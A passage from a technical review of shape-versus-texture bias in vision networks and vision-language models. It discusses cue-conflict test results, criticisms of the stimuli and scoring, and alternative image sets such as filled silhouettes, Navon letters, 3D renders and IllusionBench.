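For the 19 models with both scores, the mean shape bias was 61.6% on multiple choice and 63.9% on descriptions. GPT-4V was the only one below 50% on multiple choice. It also refused to answer in 131 of 1,280 conversations, while the other models refused in fewer than 1%. The shape bias doesn't count refusals directly, so GPT-4V's score is based on a smaller part of the set.

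The descriptions rarely mentioned both classes, as in "a cat with elephant skin". On average, about 92% of a model's descriptions mentioned at most one class. Far more often they mentioned none, in 32% of cases on average and 60% for GPT-4V. Excluding these generic descriptions would raise GPT-4V's shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9%, so the lower figure depends partly on which class the scoring method assigned to descriptions that named no object. The multiple-choice scores avoid this problem.

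### How much comes from the image encoder?

A shape bias of 62% is far above ResNet-50's 22%, and Gavrikov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to combining vision with language. But ResNet-50 is the wrong baseline for judging the effect of language, because these models don't contain one. Many contain CLIP's vision transformer, which scores about 60% on its own.

They also compared 11 of the models with their own encoders, which they tested separately with class names. This is the more informative comparison. Five models had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction:

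| Model | Change in shape bias from its encoder |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | +7.4 points |
| LLaVA v1.5 13B | +4.2 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | −3.9 points |
| Emu2-Chat | −9.5 points |

The language model can move the shape-bias score above or below the encoder's, but the mean difference across all 11 models is less than 0.1 points.

Even the largest increase in shape bias came from a drop in texture answers, not a rise in shape answers. InstructBLIP's encoder named the shape parent in 57.6% of the images and the texture parent in 29.1%. For the full model, both shares were lower, at 53.3% and 18.9%.

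Gavrikov and colleagues also calculated the error consistency between each model and its encoder, counting only the shape parent as correct, and got values from 0.514 to 0.787. They infer from the highest value that at least 20% of the decisions could differ from the encoder's, but error consistency isn't a share of images. For InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, which had the highest value, the shape matches above imply that exactly one of the two, model or encoder, was right on only about one image in ten. Their answers may have differed on more images, since two wrong answers can name different classes.

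Gavrikov and colleagues could read out the probability of each answer letter for three models, and nearly all of it usually went to a single letter. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the image's shape and texture classes in only 17.7% of cases. The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on information about both cues and that the language model then suppresses one of them. The low probabilities of the other answers fit this account, but they would also fit an encoder that had already made one cue much weaker than the other. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the decision happens in the language model.

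Using a larger language model didn't increase shape bias. On multiple choice, the LLaVA-NeXT versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters had shape biases of 59.2%, 57.2% and 56.0%. Extra training on human feedback made little difference to LLaVA v1.5. The smaller version's shape bias rose from 61.4% to 61.7%, and the larger version's fell from 64.1% to 63.4%.

### Can a prompt change the preferred cue?

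Gavrikov and colleagues gave vision-language models a version of the experiment in which people had to answer by shape or by texture. They replaced the neutral question with a request to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image and kept the 16 options. As with people, asking for shape often gave about the same result as the neutral question, while asking for texture changed the result more.

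They also replaced "shape" and "texture" with synonyms from a thesaurus. Many of these moved the score in the expected direction, although the synonyms for "texture" were less consistent, presumably because they included words such as "taste". "Pattern", which the thesaurus lists under both words, shifted the answers more towards texture.

To see how much better wording could shift the shape bias, the researchers had a second language model write the prompts. After each attempt, it received the shape bias and the share of parent answers and used them to write the next prompt. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the best prompts lowered the shape bias by about 19 points, from 68% with the neutral question to about 49%, but raised it by only about four, to about 72%.

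The share of answers that named a parent stayed roughly the same or rose, so the prompts mostly switched answers from one parent to the other. The search selected the best prompts using the test images themselves, so the same prompts might have a smaller effect on new images.

People's share of shape choices fell by a similar amount, from 96% to about 70%. They were already choosing shape almost as often as possible, whereas InternVL-Chat 1.1 was not, yet prompting it towards shape barely raised its share. No prompt made the model go by texture in most cases. At 49%, it chose shape and texture about equally often.

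Changing the images shifted shape bias much more. Adding strong noise, which destroys fine texture, raised the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 to 91.7%. Cutting each image into a grid of 28 by 28 patches and shuffling them, which destroys the shape, lowered the bias to 6.1%. After such changes, models named either the shape or the texture category less often. At these extremes one cue is largely gone, so the scores reflect which cue is still legible rather than which one the model prefers.

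### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies use cue-conflict images to test new training methods. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, tests networks whose training imitates the development of human vision. Unless otherwise stated, it reports the median of the class scores, which isn't directly comparable with the pooled scores in other papers.

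*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares ordinary image classifiers with ones that also receive guidance from language during training. The ordinary classifiers went mainly by texture, while those with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. The test images came from a new cue-conflict set based on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The results therefore support a difference between the two training methods, but they don't show how either would score on the standard cue-conflict set.

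The leading commercial systems released in 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published cue-conflict scores. The newest commercial models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, including GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Qwen-VL Max, date from 2023 and early 2024. Their scores are a poor guide to how their successors would score. LLaVA-NeXT 13B, for instance, scored seven points lower than its predecessor LLaVA v1.5 13B on multiple choice, but slightly higher on descriptions.

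## Do the images and the test procedure favour one cue?

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole frame, while the shape takes up only part of it. If this favours texture, ResNet-50's shape bias of about 22% is partly due to the images rather than the network. The human score may be biased towards shape, because participants answered by clicking icons that show object outlines. Critics also doubt that the textures are free of shape and that people can still recognise them once they cover another object.

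### Removing the texture from the background

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) edited the standard images and tested an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on each version, with the usual scoring. In one version, they painted everything outside the object white. In others, they also shrank the masked object or put it in front of a landscape. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first two.

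| Images | Shape bias | Answers naming a parent | Shape match | Texture match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Masked, on a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| Masked, on white | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| Masked, half size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| Masked, quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

Masking alone turned the network's clear preference for texture into a preference for shape. The ratio is a fair measure here, because the network named either the shape or the texture class about as often as before, and its shape answers tripled. ResNet-50 can evidently recognise many of these shapes, at least when the outline stands out against a white background.

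The scores for the smaller objects need more careful interpretation. At half size, texture answers fell by 15 percentage points, but shape answers rose by only six, and the rest went to third-class answers. At quarter size, the shape bias rose slightly again, even though the network gave far fewer shape answers than at half size and named neither parent in more than half of the images.

According to Burgert and colleagues, the background should matter so much to a CNN because the network pools local evidence from all positions. ResNet-50, for instance, averages its last feature maps over a seven-by-seven grid before classifying the image. If a cat covers 20 of the 49 positions, elephant skin fills all 49 in an unedited image but only those 20 in a masked one. Masking therefore leaves much less evidence for "elephant" in the average, while the cat's contours contribute as much as before.

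Masking removes surplus texture, but it also makes the cat's outline sharper. In an unedited image, skin continues on both sides of the outline, so only a faint contour separates the cat from its surroundings. On a white background, the outline is the sharpest edge in the picture. Wolff and Wolff acknowledge that this strengthens the shape, so 66.3% isn't obviously a fairer score than 21.4%. The landscape version has a less conspicuous outline, and its score lies between the two, but the landscape adds content that belongs to neither parent image.

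As the original background was gradually faded back in, the network's preference for texture rose roughly in a straight line, with no natural midpoint here either.

Wolff and Wolff also noticed that some images show incomplete objects, such as a knife without its tip, whereas the textures are generally complete. Removing these images by hand barely changed the shape bias on the unedited set (23.2%) but raised it from 66.3% to 72.8% on the masked set. The missing parts seem to matter mainly once the background no longer obscures the shape.

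### Area against outline

The reason for shrinking the object was geometrical. Texture fills an area, while shape lies along contours. If an object is $d$ pixels wide, its area grows with $d^2$ and the length of its contours with $d$, so

$$\frac{\text{texture pixels}}{\text{contour pixels}}\;\propto\;\frac{d^2}{d}=d$$

Halving the width leaves a quarter of the texture pixels and half of the contour pixels, which shifts the balance towards shape by a factor of two. This fits Wolff and Wolff's wider claim, based on synthetic images, that a CNN relies more on whichever cue occupies more pixels. On the masked images, reliance on texture did rise with the object's size, again roughly linearly.

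But the experiment changes more than area. Shrinking a picture of a cat in elephant skin also shrinks the cracks in the skin, and resizing blurs the finest of them. The network may have failed to detect the texture because this detail disappeared, not because the area was smaller. Cutting a smaller cat shape out of elephant skin at its original scale would separate the two explanations.

An older result seems to contradict the masking experiment. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and their CNNs still relied on texture, though less strongly than on the standard images. Wolff and Wolff point out that a filled silhouette lacks the object's inner contours, which style transfer partly preserves. The control therefore removes shape information as well as background texture. Geirhos and colleagues themselves found its results much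 harder to interpret than those for the standard set.

### A test modelled on experiments with children

In a classic experiment on word learning, a child sees a new object with a made-up name, such as "dax", and then picks another dax from several objects. One has the same shape as the first and another has the same texture. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the one with the same shape. In these experiments, the texture covers only the object, and the background is plain.

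In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted this procedure for networks. Each trial used an anchor image, a shape match and a texture match. The anchor might be a cat in elephant skin, the shape match the same cat in another texture, and the texture match another object in the same elephant skin. Only images made from the same source photograph counted as a match.

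The network processed each image up to the layer before its final classification, which produces a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers then compared the anchor's embedding $a$ with each of the other two, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The researchers counted a decision as shape if the shape match had the higher similarity, and as texture otherwise. This procedure rules out answers from a third class, and it also works for untrained networks and unfamiliar objects. They covered the background with a white mask at six opacity levels, from fully transparent to fully opaque. At each level they drew 28 trials for each of the 1,200 conflict images, or 33,600 trials per level, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

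On the original images, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 made shape decisions in only 2% of trials. Every network made more of them as the background faded. With a fully white background, the results were as follows:

| Network | Shape decisions on white |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | slightly over half |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 70–80% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 70–80% |
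| CNN trained on video from one child's head camera | 70–80% |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels (DINO) | nearly 100% |

Tartaglini and colleagues also scored the networks trained with labels using the original method and found a very similar pattern. So two groups using different procedures found that removing the background texture shifts ResNet-50 from a strong preference for texture to a moderate preference for shape.

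Even an untrained ResNet-50 made many shape decisions. The anchor and the shape match had the same outline in the same place, so overlapping pixels alone could have made their embeddings similar. To test this, the researchers placed the objects at random positions and varied their size from 20% to 100% of the original. The scores then differed more between networks but stayed above 50%, so overlap can't account for the whole effect.

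The preference for shape was less consistent with unfamiliar objects. Tartaglini and colleagues combined 16 simple shapes with 16 photographed textures on a white background. All networks preferred shape when the objects were small and aligned. As the objects got larger, most networks chose shape less often, and some came to prefer texture. The study's summary reports a preference for shape across all three experiments, which is too strong a claim for the largest unfamiliar objects.

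Kim and colleagues doubt that this test is sensitive enough. They applied it to ResNet-50s trained in different ways, including three trained to rely on shape, and found no significant difference from the baseline for any group. With only three networks in the shape-trained group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. They also object that the design leaves out local shape. This objection applies to the unfamiliar objects but hardly to the masked standard images, which keep any contours inside the object that style transfer preserved.

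### Why the background doesn't explain people

As Tartaglini and colleagues themselves note, people saw the unedited images, with texture from edge to edge, and still classified them almost entirely by shape. Any advantage the background gives texture had little effect on people, so it can't fully explain the gap between them and ResNet-50.

Networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. A person who sees a cat-shaped contour in a field of elephant skin can treat the skin outside the contour as background, whereas a network that averages over positions uses it as evidence for "elephant". If this is right, the unedited images do reveal a difference between people and CNNs, but part of that difference is in how they handle backgrounds. A low shape bias would then be a poor measure of how a network weighs the shape and surface of a single object.

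### Shape and colour inside the texture

Burgert and colleagues object that the textures also contain shape information. In one of their examples, a boat has a texture made from chairs, and pieces of chair remain visible. If a network classifies the image as "chair", the scoring counts this as a texture match, although the network may have recognised the shape of a chair leg.

Kim and colleagues looked for such leakage statistically. For each class, they measured how often ImageNet-trained networks named the texture parent in the standard images, and how often they recognised silhouettes and edge drawings. They then compared the rankings of the classes using Kendall's rank correlation. This measure goes through all pairs of classes and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). Without ties, it is

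$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Sixteen classes form 120 pairs. If two rankings agree on 90 pairs and disagree on 30, $\tau$ is 0.5. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Pure textures should be unrelated to silhouettes or edges, but the rankings were noticeably correlated. Kim and colleagues conclude that the textures also contained shape information.

That is one possible explanation. Another is that some classes are easy for networks in any form. A network that readily answers "bird" will do well on both bird textures and bird silhouettes, even if the feathers contain no trace of a bird's outline. The pictures themselves are better evidence, since whole clocks are visible in a clock texture.

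Kim and colleagues also found that success with the shape parent correlated with success with edge drawings but not with silhouettes, and they count this against the images. This objection is weaker than it sounds because Geirhos and colleagues define shape to include inner contours, which edge drawings contain and silhouettes don't. Still, the result means a high shape match on the standard set isn't good evidence that a network uses an object's overall outline.

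Small shapes are hard to keep out of the texture images for man-made objects. The surface of a car or a boat is painted metal, which Kim and colleagues call uninformative because it identifies neither. The photographs of many objects side by side are more informative, but they also show the objects' shape. Animal skin and fur mostly avoid this problem, so one could score only the 375 conflict images with an animal texture and see whether the preference for texture persists.

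Every texture, including animal skin, also carries colour. Networks recognised the source objects as well in greyscale as in colour, so they can do without it, but colour may still influence their choice when it matches only one of the two images combined in a cue-conflict image. Converting the finished cue-conflict images to greyscale would test this more directly.

### Can people recognise both cues?

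Kim and colleagues tested whether the cues are legible by asking people to name them. The study's main text mentions 88 participants, but according to the appendix, 66 of them rated the researchers' own new images and only 22 rated the standard set. These 22 first saw three original photographs per class as examples, then gave both a shape class and a texture class for each image.

The participants named the intended shape in 78% of cases and the intended texture in 42%. Guessing among 16 classes would give about 6%, so people can name the texture far more often than guessing would allow, but they still fail more than half the time. A different group of participants had recognised almost all of the texture photographs before style transfer, so much of the loss must come from combining the two pictures.

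Agreement between participants shows the same imbalance, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.7 for shape and 0.3 for texture. Fleiss' kappa has the same form as Cohen's kappa but works for any number of people. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of participants who give the same answer, averaged over the images. The expected agreement is what that share would be if everyone answered at random with the same overall frequencies. If participants used all 16 classes equally often, the expected agreement is 1/16, and these kappa values mean that two people gave the same answer roughly three quarters of the time for shape and a third of the time for texture.

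For people, then, the images favour shape, because the textures are harder to recognise. This probably accounts for a good part of the human preference for shape, though not all of it. Someone with no preference would pick at random when they recognised both cues. If they recognised the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, independently of each other, they would name the shape in about 62% of images and the texture in about 26%, which gives a shape bias of 71%. People in the original experiment saw each image only briefly and may have recognised fewer textures. But even if they recognised only 20%, the same calculation gives 85%, which is still below the human score.

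CNNs show the opposite imbalance on the same images, naming the texture parent more often than the shape parent. A texture that strongly influences a network can be hard for a person to identify. A cue's strength is therefore hard to describe without specifying whether it is for people or CNNs, and no single mixture of shape and texture is likely to be balanced for both.

### The answer icons

Burgert and colleagues suspect that the outline icons on the answer screen encouraged shape answers, especially when participants were unsure which cue to go by. Tartaglini and colleagues also suggest that someone who had noticed both the cat and the elephant skin might choose the cat after seeing its outline among the icons.

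The icons appeared only after the image and the noise had gone, so they can't have changed what participants saw. They could still have influenced the choice between two things that participants remembered, even though the instructions were neutral.

Geirhos and colleagues also told some groups which cue to use, but those groups' answers don't establish whether the icons steered people towards shape. The group told to use shape answered much like the neutral group, as expected if people go by shape of their own accord, but also if the icons had already steered the neutral group towards shape. The group told to use texture is more informative, because the instruction should have greatly weakened any influence from the icons, and this group still showed a substantial shape bias. But illegible textures may have contributed to that bias, and the group used the same icons as everyone else.

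A less noticed control is more direct evidence against the objection. Five people classified the 48 texture photographs using the same screen of icons and got almost all of them right. Their median reaction time was 769 milliseconds, compared with 772 for five others who classified whole objects. Outline icons evidently don't make it hard to report a texture when no shape competes with it.

The icons would also need a very large effect to account for the result. About 96 of every 100 human answers that named a parent named the shape. If people would otherwise have split evenly, the icons would have to have added 46 of those 96 answers. The icons could still have had a smaller effect, including on the children tested by Huber and colleagues, who also answered by pointing at icons.

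Repeating the test with words instead of icons would show whether the icons affect people's choices. Burgert and colleagues used words in their own experiment, where participants chose from an alphabetical grid of class names or clicked "not clear". But they showed ordinary photographs with one cue suppressed, so we can't tell from their results how people would respond to the standard cue-conflict images.

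### Which premises survive

The test assumes that both cues are present in each image and that each cue points only to its own parent. Both cues are present. The assumption that each points only to its own parent is roughly right for animal textures, apart from their colour, but often wrong for man-made objects, where a "texture" answer may be a response to small shapes.

The test relies on both cues being recognisable, but people can recognise most of the shapes and fewer than half of the textures. ResNet-50 recognises many of the shapes only after masking, so its low shape match on the unedited images doesn't show that it can't use shape.

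The assumption that the two cues are equally strong doesn't hold. The same network can score 21% or 66% depending on the background, and there is no better reason to call one background neutral than the other. The 50% line therefore can't separate networks that inherently prefer shape from those that inherently prefer texture. A network's score describes its preference on a particular set of images.

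Comparisons on identical images are more reliable. People and ResNet-50 differ by more than 70 points on the standard set, a gap that seems too large for either illegible textures or the icons to produce. Small differences between networks are less reliable, because fading the background raised some networks' scores much more than others'.

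## How else can two classes be put into one image?

Style transfer gives an experimenter little control over either cue, and the texture spreads into the background. Other researchers have cut textures out with a stencil, built large letters from small ones, put patterns on 3D models, and used an image generator to arrange a scene into a shape. Each method controls something that style transfer doesn't, but usually introduces another drawback.

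### Silhouettes filled with another texture

The simplest method uses one object's silhouette as a stencil and another object's texture as the filling. Geirhos and colleagues made their control images this way. If $m(x)$ is 1 for a pixel inside the silhouette and 0 outside it, and $T$ is the texture photograph, the finished image is

$$I(x)=m(x)\,T(x)+\bigl(1-m(x)\bigr)\cdot\text{white}$$

Turning each of the 48 textures to ten different angles gave 480 fillings for the 160 silhouettes. Thirty-two people each classified 160 images and never saw the same silhouette twice.

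These images keep the object's exact silhouette and fill it with a piece of the original texture photograph, changed only by the rotation. No network is used to make them, so the method can't bias the texture toward networks related to VGG-19. But the images lose the object's inner contours and keep any small shapes in the texture, such as whole bottles. This is probably one reason why Geirhos and colleagues found that they lack a clear distinction between shape and texture.

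People still went mainly by shape, although they took slightly longer than with the style-transfer images (a median of 881 milliseconds against 828).

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested VGG-19 on 40 filled silhouettes, half animals and half man-made objects. The silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an elephant filled with a sock pattern. The network's output could be any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

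| Result for VGG-19 | 20 man-made shapes | 20 animal shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape label ranked first | 5 | 0 |
| Shape label among the top five | 7 | 1 |
| Texture label among the top five | 3 | 4 |
| Shape label more probable than texture label | 14 | 3 |
| Mean probability of the shape label | 17.9% | 1.75% |
| Mean probability of the texture label | 3.2% | 3.7% |

For five of the 40 images, the network's top prediction was the class that supplied the shape, and for four it was the class that supplied the texture. For the other 31 it was neither. The network classified an airplane filled with otter fur as a hatchet, and ranked nail and hook next. People in pilot tests had no trouble naming the shapes.

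The usual ratio gives a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%, but with only nine answers the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 86%. If the network had to choose between the two parent classes, it would pick the shape in 17 of the 40 images, or 43%. So the test mainly shows that VGG-19 recognized neither the shape nor the texture in most of these images. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, says that networks classified by texture when the two cues conflicted, and gives the golf-ball teapot as the example. Four texture answers in 40 are too few to support that claim.

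The difference between man-made objects and animals is more informative. Baker and colleagues suggest several explanations. A sofa can be covered in any fabric, so its surface is a poor guide to its class, whereas a leopard's fur varies little. An animal's outline also changes when it moves. Alternatively, the network may use only short stretches of contour, which identify many man-made objects but look similar across animals.

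Another of their experiments supports the last explanation. When they rearranged silhouettes to keep the local contours but destroy the overall shape, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes along the contour had the opposite effect: people still recognized the objects easily, but the networks failed. A "shape" answer to a filled silhouette may therefore come from a few short sections of its edge.

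Baker and colleagues also used conflicts that required no editing. They collected photographs of 20 glass figurines, such as a goose and a polar bear. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 ranked the right label first for any of them, and many of the wrong answers were things made of glass, such as "goblet", "vase" and "water jug". VGG-19 did rank "grand piano" second for a glass piano, but it missed five other glass pianos. Because the photographs show real objects, digital editing can't have caused these failures. But the experimenter can't vary shape and texture separately, and the reflections and transparency of glass make the results harder still to interpret.

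### Large letters made of small letters

In all the images so far, the shape and the texture differ in kind, which makes it hard to say when they are equally strong. Navon figures avoid much of this problem. The psychologist David Navon introduced them in the 1970s to study how people perceive wholes and details. A typical figure is a large H made of many small S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small letters as the texture.

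Hermann and colleagues made a set for testing networks as follows:

1. They combined each of the 26 letters in the large role with each of the 26 in the small role, which gives 676 combinations.
2. They drew each combination at five positions in the image, for 3,380 images.
3. They removed the 130 images in which both letters were the same, leaving 3,250.
4. They turned each image by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction.

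When a large letter is made of small ones, both labels come from the same alphabet, so an H made of S's has an exact counterpart, an S made of H's. Swapping the classes changes only the scale of each letter, whereas in the standard set it also changes the photographs. Hermann and colleagues point out that the lowest possible error rate is known and is the same for identifying the large letter and the small ones. That rate is unknown for the style-transfer images, where a shape may be unrecoverable.

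The large and small letters differ in number as well as scale. The large letter appears once and the small one many times, so a network that misreads one small copy still has many others. The small letters are also shapes themselves, so a preference for them would be a preference for small shapes over large ones, which doesn't tell us much about textures such as fur or cracked skin.

ImageNet has no labels for letters, so an ordinary ImageNet network can't name either letter without some retraining. Hermann and colleagues used the figures to compare how easily networks learn each letter, and found that networks could learn the large one at least as accurately as the small one. Navon measured speed in people and found that they process the large letter faster.

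Hermann and colleagues also built a third set from ImageNet-C, which contains photographs degraded by fog, motion blur, noise and other corruptions. The object is the "shape" label and the kind of corruption is the "texture" label. With 19 objects, 19 corruptions at five levels and 50 photographs for each combination, each version of the set has 90,250 images. The photographs are varied and realistic, but fog isn't evidence for any object class, so a network that labels a foggy cat "cat" has resisted damage to the picture rather than evidence for a second object.

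### Textures on 3D models

A filled silhouette is flat, but a photograph shows form through shading. In a photograph of an elephant, for example, the belly is darker than the back, and the ear casts a shadow on the neck. Shading is hard to separate from surface markings in a photograph but easy in a 3D model, because the computer calculates it from the form alone.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, used 100 models from ShapeNet, a collection of digital 3D objects. There were ten models in each of ten classes: fish, elephants, butterflies, birds, bears, helmets, mailboxes, bathtubs, mugs and phones. They made two versions of every image:

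1. They rendered each model with a white surface on a black background from 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, which gave 1,200 pictures.
2. For the shaded version, they multiplied the brightness of each pixel by the colour of the matching pixel in a texture photograph.
3. For the flat version, they first set the whole object to full brightness and then multiplied in the same way.
4. They repeated this with 100 textures, ten per class, for 120,000 images of each version.

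The image is $I(x)=s(x)\,T(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the brightness of the white model and $T(x)$ is the texture. Where the model is at half its maximum brightness, a texture pixel with red, green and blue values of 160, 150 and 140 becomes 80, 75 and 70. In the flat version, the pixel keeps its original values, so the two versions differ only in shading. In both versions, the pattern lies flat in the picture, so stripes don't bend around a mug as they would on a real one.

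Cutler and colleagues tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. The table gives the average for the five networks next to the results for about 125 students.

| Observer | Flat: shape named | Flat: texture named | Shaded: shape named | Shaded: texture named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks (average) | 35% | 27% | 46% | 19% |
| People, told which cue to name | 87% | 56% | 92% | about 58% |

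Shading raised the networks' average shape bias from 56% to 70%. It added a good number of shape answers, whereas Sobel filtering raised shape bias mostly by reducing a network's texture answers. All five networks preferred shape on the shaded images, and only Swin preferred texture on the flat ones.

The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on flat images and 69% on shaded ones, compared with about 22% on the standard set. The two higher figures are close to what Wolff and Wolff measured after masking the background of the standard images. This is further evidence that the network's strong preference for texture depends on texture surrounding the object.

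Two of the ResNet-50s had training meant to make them rely on shape, one with stylized images and the other with blurred images. On shaded images they scored 72% and 70%, at most three points more than the ordinary version. Training that changes a model's score on the standard set may therefore have little effect on its score for other kinds of conflict.

The choice of textures also favours shape in this study. Half the classes are man-made, and the researchers cropped each texture photograph until no background remained, so a close-up of a mug or a bathtub shows little more than a glossy surface. Even people looking for the texture named it in only 56% of the flat images.

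An earlier experiment with more distinctive textures had the opposite result. *3DB* (2021) describes a tool for testing image models on rendered scenes. The researchers put seven animal skins on eight 3D models, then rendered the 56 resulting objects in many poses. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, lost 90 to 95% of its accuracy on images it had classified correctly with their original surface, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. The more distinctive textures are a likely reason for the disagreement, but the two studies also used different networks, objects and backgrounds.

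### What people and networks do with shading

People and networks did different tasks in Cutler and colleagues' study, so comparing their scores needs some care. People named the shape in 160 images and then the texture in another 160, so their scores measure how well they can recognise each cue when asked. The networks got no such instruction, so their scores measure which cue had more influence on their answers.

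Cutler and colleagues argue that the networks' texture answers can't explain the gap in shape recognition. People named the shape in 87% of the flat images, while the networks named either the shape or the texture in only about 61%. Each network would still have trailed people even if all its texture answers had been shape answers.

The answers support the argument, but the scoring may understate how well the networks did. Cutler and colleagues added up the probabilities of selected ImageNet labels for each class. ImageNet has dozens of bird labels, but their "bird" class includes only nine, all for small or medium-sized birds such as robins and magpies. A network got no credit for recognising a model as an ostrich or a flamingo.

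In a tenth of the images in each version, the shape and texture come from the same class. People never saw these images, but the networks may have been tested on them, since there is no mention of excluding them in the description of those tests. If so, they would add equally to the shape and texture answers and pull the shape bias towards 50%.

A second experiment compared typical viewpoints, which show the object from the front or side, to unusual ones from behind, which hide its distinctive parts. People named the shape correctly 95% of the time from typical viewpoints, with or without shading. From unusual ones, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks instead gained more from shading at typical viewpoints (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points).

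Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's 3D structure, and that it helps them most when the outline is ambiguous. They conclude that networks treat shading as one more surface pattern, and that it helps networks most when the image resembles the training photographs. This is plausible, but people had little room to improve on 95%, so part of the human pattern may be a ceiling effect. The networks had room to improve at both viewpoints, which makes their result easier to interpret.

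The researchers also retrained ViT to name the shapes, using only shaded images. Before retraining, it named 62% of the shaded shapes. Retraining only its last layer raised this to 97.7%, and it then named 83.4% of the flat shapes. The researchers infer that the network already represented these shapes but gave them too little weight.

However, these scores come from the full image set, which includes the training images. Even the 20% of images held out from training showed the same 100 models with the same 100 textures. The network may have learned to recognise 100 particular objects, and it's unclear how well it would recognise an elephant it had never seen.

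### Scenes arranged into a shape

Image generators can replace the texture with a whole scene. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, a set of pictures in which, for example, the houses and streets of a medieval village form the shape of an animal.

They made the images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture fits a written description. An added module called ControlNet lets the user specify where things should go. The procedure has three steps:

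1. Choose a black-and-white picture of a shape, such as a bird, a brand's logo or an emoji.
2. Choose one of 11 scenes, such as a forest, an ocean, a museum or Times Square, and describe it in words.
3. Let the diffusion model paint the scene while ControlNet steers the layout towards the shape.

A setting controls how strongly the shape affects the layout. Hemmat and colleagues kept this setting within a range where they could see the shapes clearly.

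| Part of IllusionBench | Shape classes | Shape pictures | Images | Images per shape picture and scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 16 | 48 | 6,864 | 13 |
| Logos | 21 brands | 39 | 5,577 | 13 |
| Icons | 6 broad categories | 456 | 20,064 | 4 |

The 16 object classes are those of the standard set, except that four were replaced by similar classes with more distinctive shapes. Sixty people checked samples from all three parts and named the shape correctly in 96 to 97% of cases. They had seen worked examples first, and Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with models' scores.

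Hemmat and colleagues asked vision-language models for the shape, the scene, or both, and checked whether the right word appeared in the reply. They call the share of correct replies shape recall and scene recall. A model can get a perfect score on both, so the cues don't compete for a single answer as they do in a cue-conflict test. Low shape recall therefore means the model failed to report the shape even when asked for it.

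The models included GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and several versions of LLaVA. Most had a shape recall between 10% and 30%, so they usually missed the shape. Guessing would give about 6% on the 16 objects and 17% on the six icon categories, so some of the icon results may be close to chance. Nearly all the models named the scene more often than the shape. GPT-4o had the best shape recall on all three parts. Unfamiliarity with the logos doesn't explain the failures on them, because the scores include only logos that the model recognised in plain black and white.

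Showing models up to eight solved examples didn't reliably help. Hemmat and colleagues then trained CLIP on five of the scenes and tested it on the other six, with different shape pictures. Changing only the final layer gave an average accuracy of at most 22%, while retraining the whole network gave up to 73%. CLIP's existing features seem to contain little usable information about these shapes, though the network can learn to extract it. ViT reached 83 to 98% after similar last-layer training, but CLIP faced a harder test because its test shapes were new.

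All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't tell us how well current systems would do.

Hemmat and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning style transfer:

- The standard images don't show a coherent scene, only one shape under one uniform texture.
- Style transfer damages the shape and removes the contrast between the object and its background.
- The older algorithms mix up shape and texture and often fail to reproduce fine patterns.

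The second and third reasons fit Kim and colleagues' finding that people can't always recognise the shape or the texture in the standard images. The first depends more on what the images are for. A test of which cue wins works better with simple images that have two clear labels, whereas a village in the shape of a bird contains dozens of objects, each with its own shape and texture. If a model's answer is "a village", it is correct, but we can't tell whether the model used the roofs, the stone walls or the general look of the place. IllusionBench therefore tests whether a model can recognise a large form made of other things, much like a Navon figure made of houses instead of letters. It can't replace the standard set as a measure of shape against texture.

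### Coarse and fine detail from two pictures

The hybrid images of Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba look like cue-conflict images at first, because each one also combines two subjects. The method blurs one picture so that only its coarse light and dark areas remain. From the other it keeps only what blurring would remove, namely the fine edges and markings. The hybrid is the sum of the two:

$$H=\text{blur}(A)+\bigl(B-\text{blur}(B)\bigr)$$

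People mainly see picture B up close, but from across the room they see picture A, because the eye can no longer resolve the fine detail.

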